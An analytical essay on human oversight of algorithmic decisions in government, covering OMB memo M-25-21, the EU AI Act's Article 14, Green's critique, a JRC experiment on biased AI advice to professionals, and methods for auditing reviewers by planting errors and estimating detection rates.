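The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, on federal agencies' use of AI, in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. A tool can be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover a county's child-welfare score.

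Like the AI Act, neither set of rules fixes a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Can people do what these rules assume?

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, because they miss the tool's errors and often override it when it is right. Second, he argues, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and both it and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

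In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because the score was not to be the determining factor, which assumed that judges could limit its influence on their decisions.

Green's first claim is more convincing as a warning than as a general rule. Participants in the Dutch immigration experiment rejected many wrong recommendations, and West Point cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors is also better than no reviewer, as long as she introduces fewer errors than she catches.

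But that reply assumes that the agency would have used the tool anyway. Suppose officials working alone make 45 wrong decisions in every 1,000. A new tool makes 100, and its reviewer corrects 40 without introducing any new errors. That leaves 60, so claimants are still worse off than before. If the agency bought the tool only because it could promise human review, the promise caused the harm. This part of Green's argument is the hardest to answer. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers would need to know which tools an agency would have rejected without that promise.

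A different reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. A claimant can tell a caseworker why she applied late, and the caseworker can decide that the reason is good enough. Error rates don't measure this. It is a good argument for keeping a caseworker in the process, but an agency should not assume that the same caseworker can also catch a fraud model's errors.

The AI Act also treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Under Article 14, oversight is particularly important for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. If those requirements work, reviewers will have fewer errors to catch, but the Act does not expressly require an agency to show that its reviewers catch those that remain.

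Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and support its plan for human review with evidence. The public could then examine and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. This would take time, and a small council might not be able to afford the research. A trial before adoption can also miss problems that develop later, such as the habit of accepting advice that is usually right, so the agency would have to keep checking for them after adoption.

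### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents a biased tool from causing discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

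The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, or if the person they lent to had returned more money.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender.

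Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and discriminated against Italians.

The reviewers did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more readily than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. But the generic AI still changed which gender the reviewers favoured. Reviewers can evidently ignore most of a tool's advice and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are preventing discrimination.

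This is relevant to Article 14 because the professionals had much of what it requires. They knew the tool's main flaw, could see its effects on the screen, and were free to reject any recommendation.

The European Commission (2025) reasonably concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. However, this result comes from comparing professionals using AI with professionals working alone. If the generic AI had made every choice itself, its strong preference for men would presumably have had much more effect, because the professionals followed it only loosely. They may therefore have reduced its discrimination considerably without eliminating it.

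Participants also had a financial incentive that worked against fairness. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, even the generic version, so someone who overrode it to avoid discriminating could expect to earn less. Employers can create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A benefits office has different aims, but a caseworker with a target for recovered overpayments could face the same conflict.

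Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced choices about as strongly without AI as with either version of it. The experiment therefore shows that the advice didn't stop people from acting on preferences they already had, but not that it made them more selective.

The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Officials who review fraud scores often have the same complaint, and their agencies usually don't know whether the decisions were right either.

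### An audit of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an agency's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and overturns 30, of which 20 were wrong and 10 were right.

| | Tool was wrong | Tool was right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overturned it | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewer accepted it | 30 | 940 |

She caught 20 of the 50 errors (40%) but added ten wrong decisions of her own, so the total fell only from 50 to 40. If each file took her ten minutes, she spent almost 167 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each wrong decision avoided. Improving the tool's accuracy from 95% to 96% would have achieved the same reduction.

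A colleague who also overturned 30, but was right in only eight cases, would leave 42 errors and add 22, for a total of 64. Without any review there would have been 50. Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%. When all errors matter equally, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right.

The first reviewer's 167 hours were probably well spent if her 20 corrections saved families from wrongful refusals and her ten mistakes were small overpayments.

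A real agency would not know the numbers in the table. It could work out the top row without much effort by asking an experienced colleague to re-examine the 30 overrides without seeing who decided what. The bottom row is harder to work out because the 30 missed errors are scattered among 970 accepted recommendations. A random check of 100 of those would find about three errors. If it found exactly three, the true share of errors among the accepted recommendations could plausibly be from under 1% to over 8%, or about six to 80 missed errors.

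### Planting errors

An agency can estimate what reviewers miss more efficiently by planting errors. It prepares files with recommendations it knows are wrong, mixes them with ordinary work, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly show screeners images of bags with weapons in them.

If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 40%. The approximate 95% interval for a share *p* measured on *n* cases is

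*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which here gives 40% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 30% to 50%. With 25 planted errors the interval would run from about 21% to 59%, and with 400 from about 35% to 45%. Applied to the 50 real errors in the example, a rate of 30% to 50% means that reviewers catch between 15 and 25 of them. After adding the ten mistaken overrides, between 35 and 45 wrong decisions remain.

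The formula treats every planted case as an independent test. If three people reviewed all 100, and one of them is much better than the others, the interval understates the uncertainty about the rest of the office.

The estimate will also overstate reviewers' accuracy if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. Adding 100 files with planted errors to 1,000 ordinary files would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to nearly 14%, and reviewers who notice the increase may check more carefully than usual. Planting one file for every 100 real ones would be less noticeable, but including 100 planted files would then require 10,000 real ones. Some planted files should contain correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who learned to recognise the test files could score perfectly by rejecting them all.

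Planted files can also test for discrimination. The agency could prepare pairs of files that contain the same wrong refusal and differ only in the claimant's name, then give the two files in each pair to different reviewers. If reviewers correct the refusal more often for one group of names, the review itself treats people unequally, and an overall detection rate would not reveal it.

The method needs cases with a clear right answer, so it works for a miscounted payslip but not for a dispute over good cause. The agency should use invented or closed cases, and remove them before anything is paid or refused, so that no real claimant loses money because of a test. Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not where. If managers used the scores to discipline individuals, reviewers might protect themselves by overturning anything that looked slightly odd.

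For ordinary cases, the agency would need to record:

- the recommendation, the version of the tool, and any reasons or confidence figure on the screen
- the official's own answer before she saw the recommendation, where the agency asks for one
- her final decision, and her reason if she departed from the recommendation
- which documents she opened and for how long
- what emerged later, for instance on appeal or in a random re-check of accepted recommendations

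Opening a document doesn't prove that a reviewer read it, but a reviewer who accepted 200 refusals without opening a single file has not been meaningfully involved in them. The agency should separate refusals from approvals in its records of which files reviewers open, and keep those records until the deadline for appeals has passed, even where the AI Act would let it delete the tool's own logs after six months.
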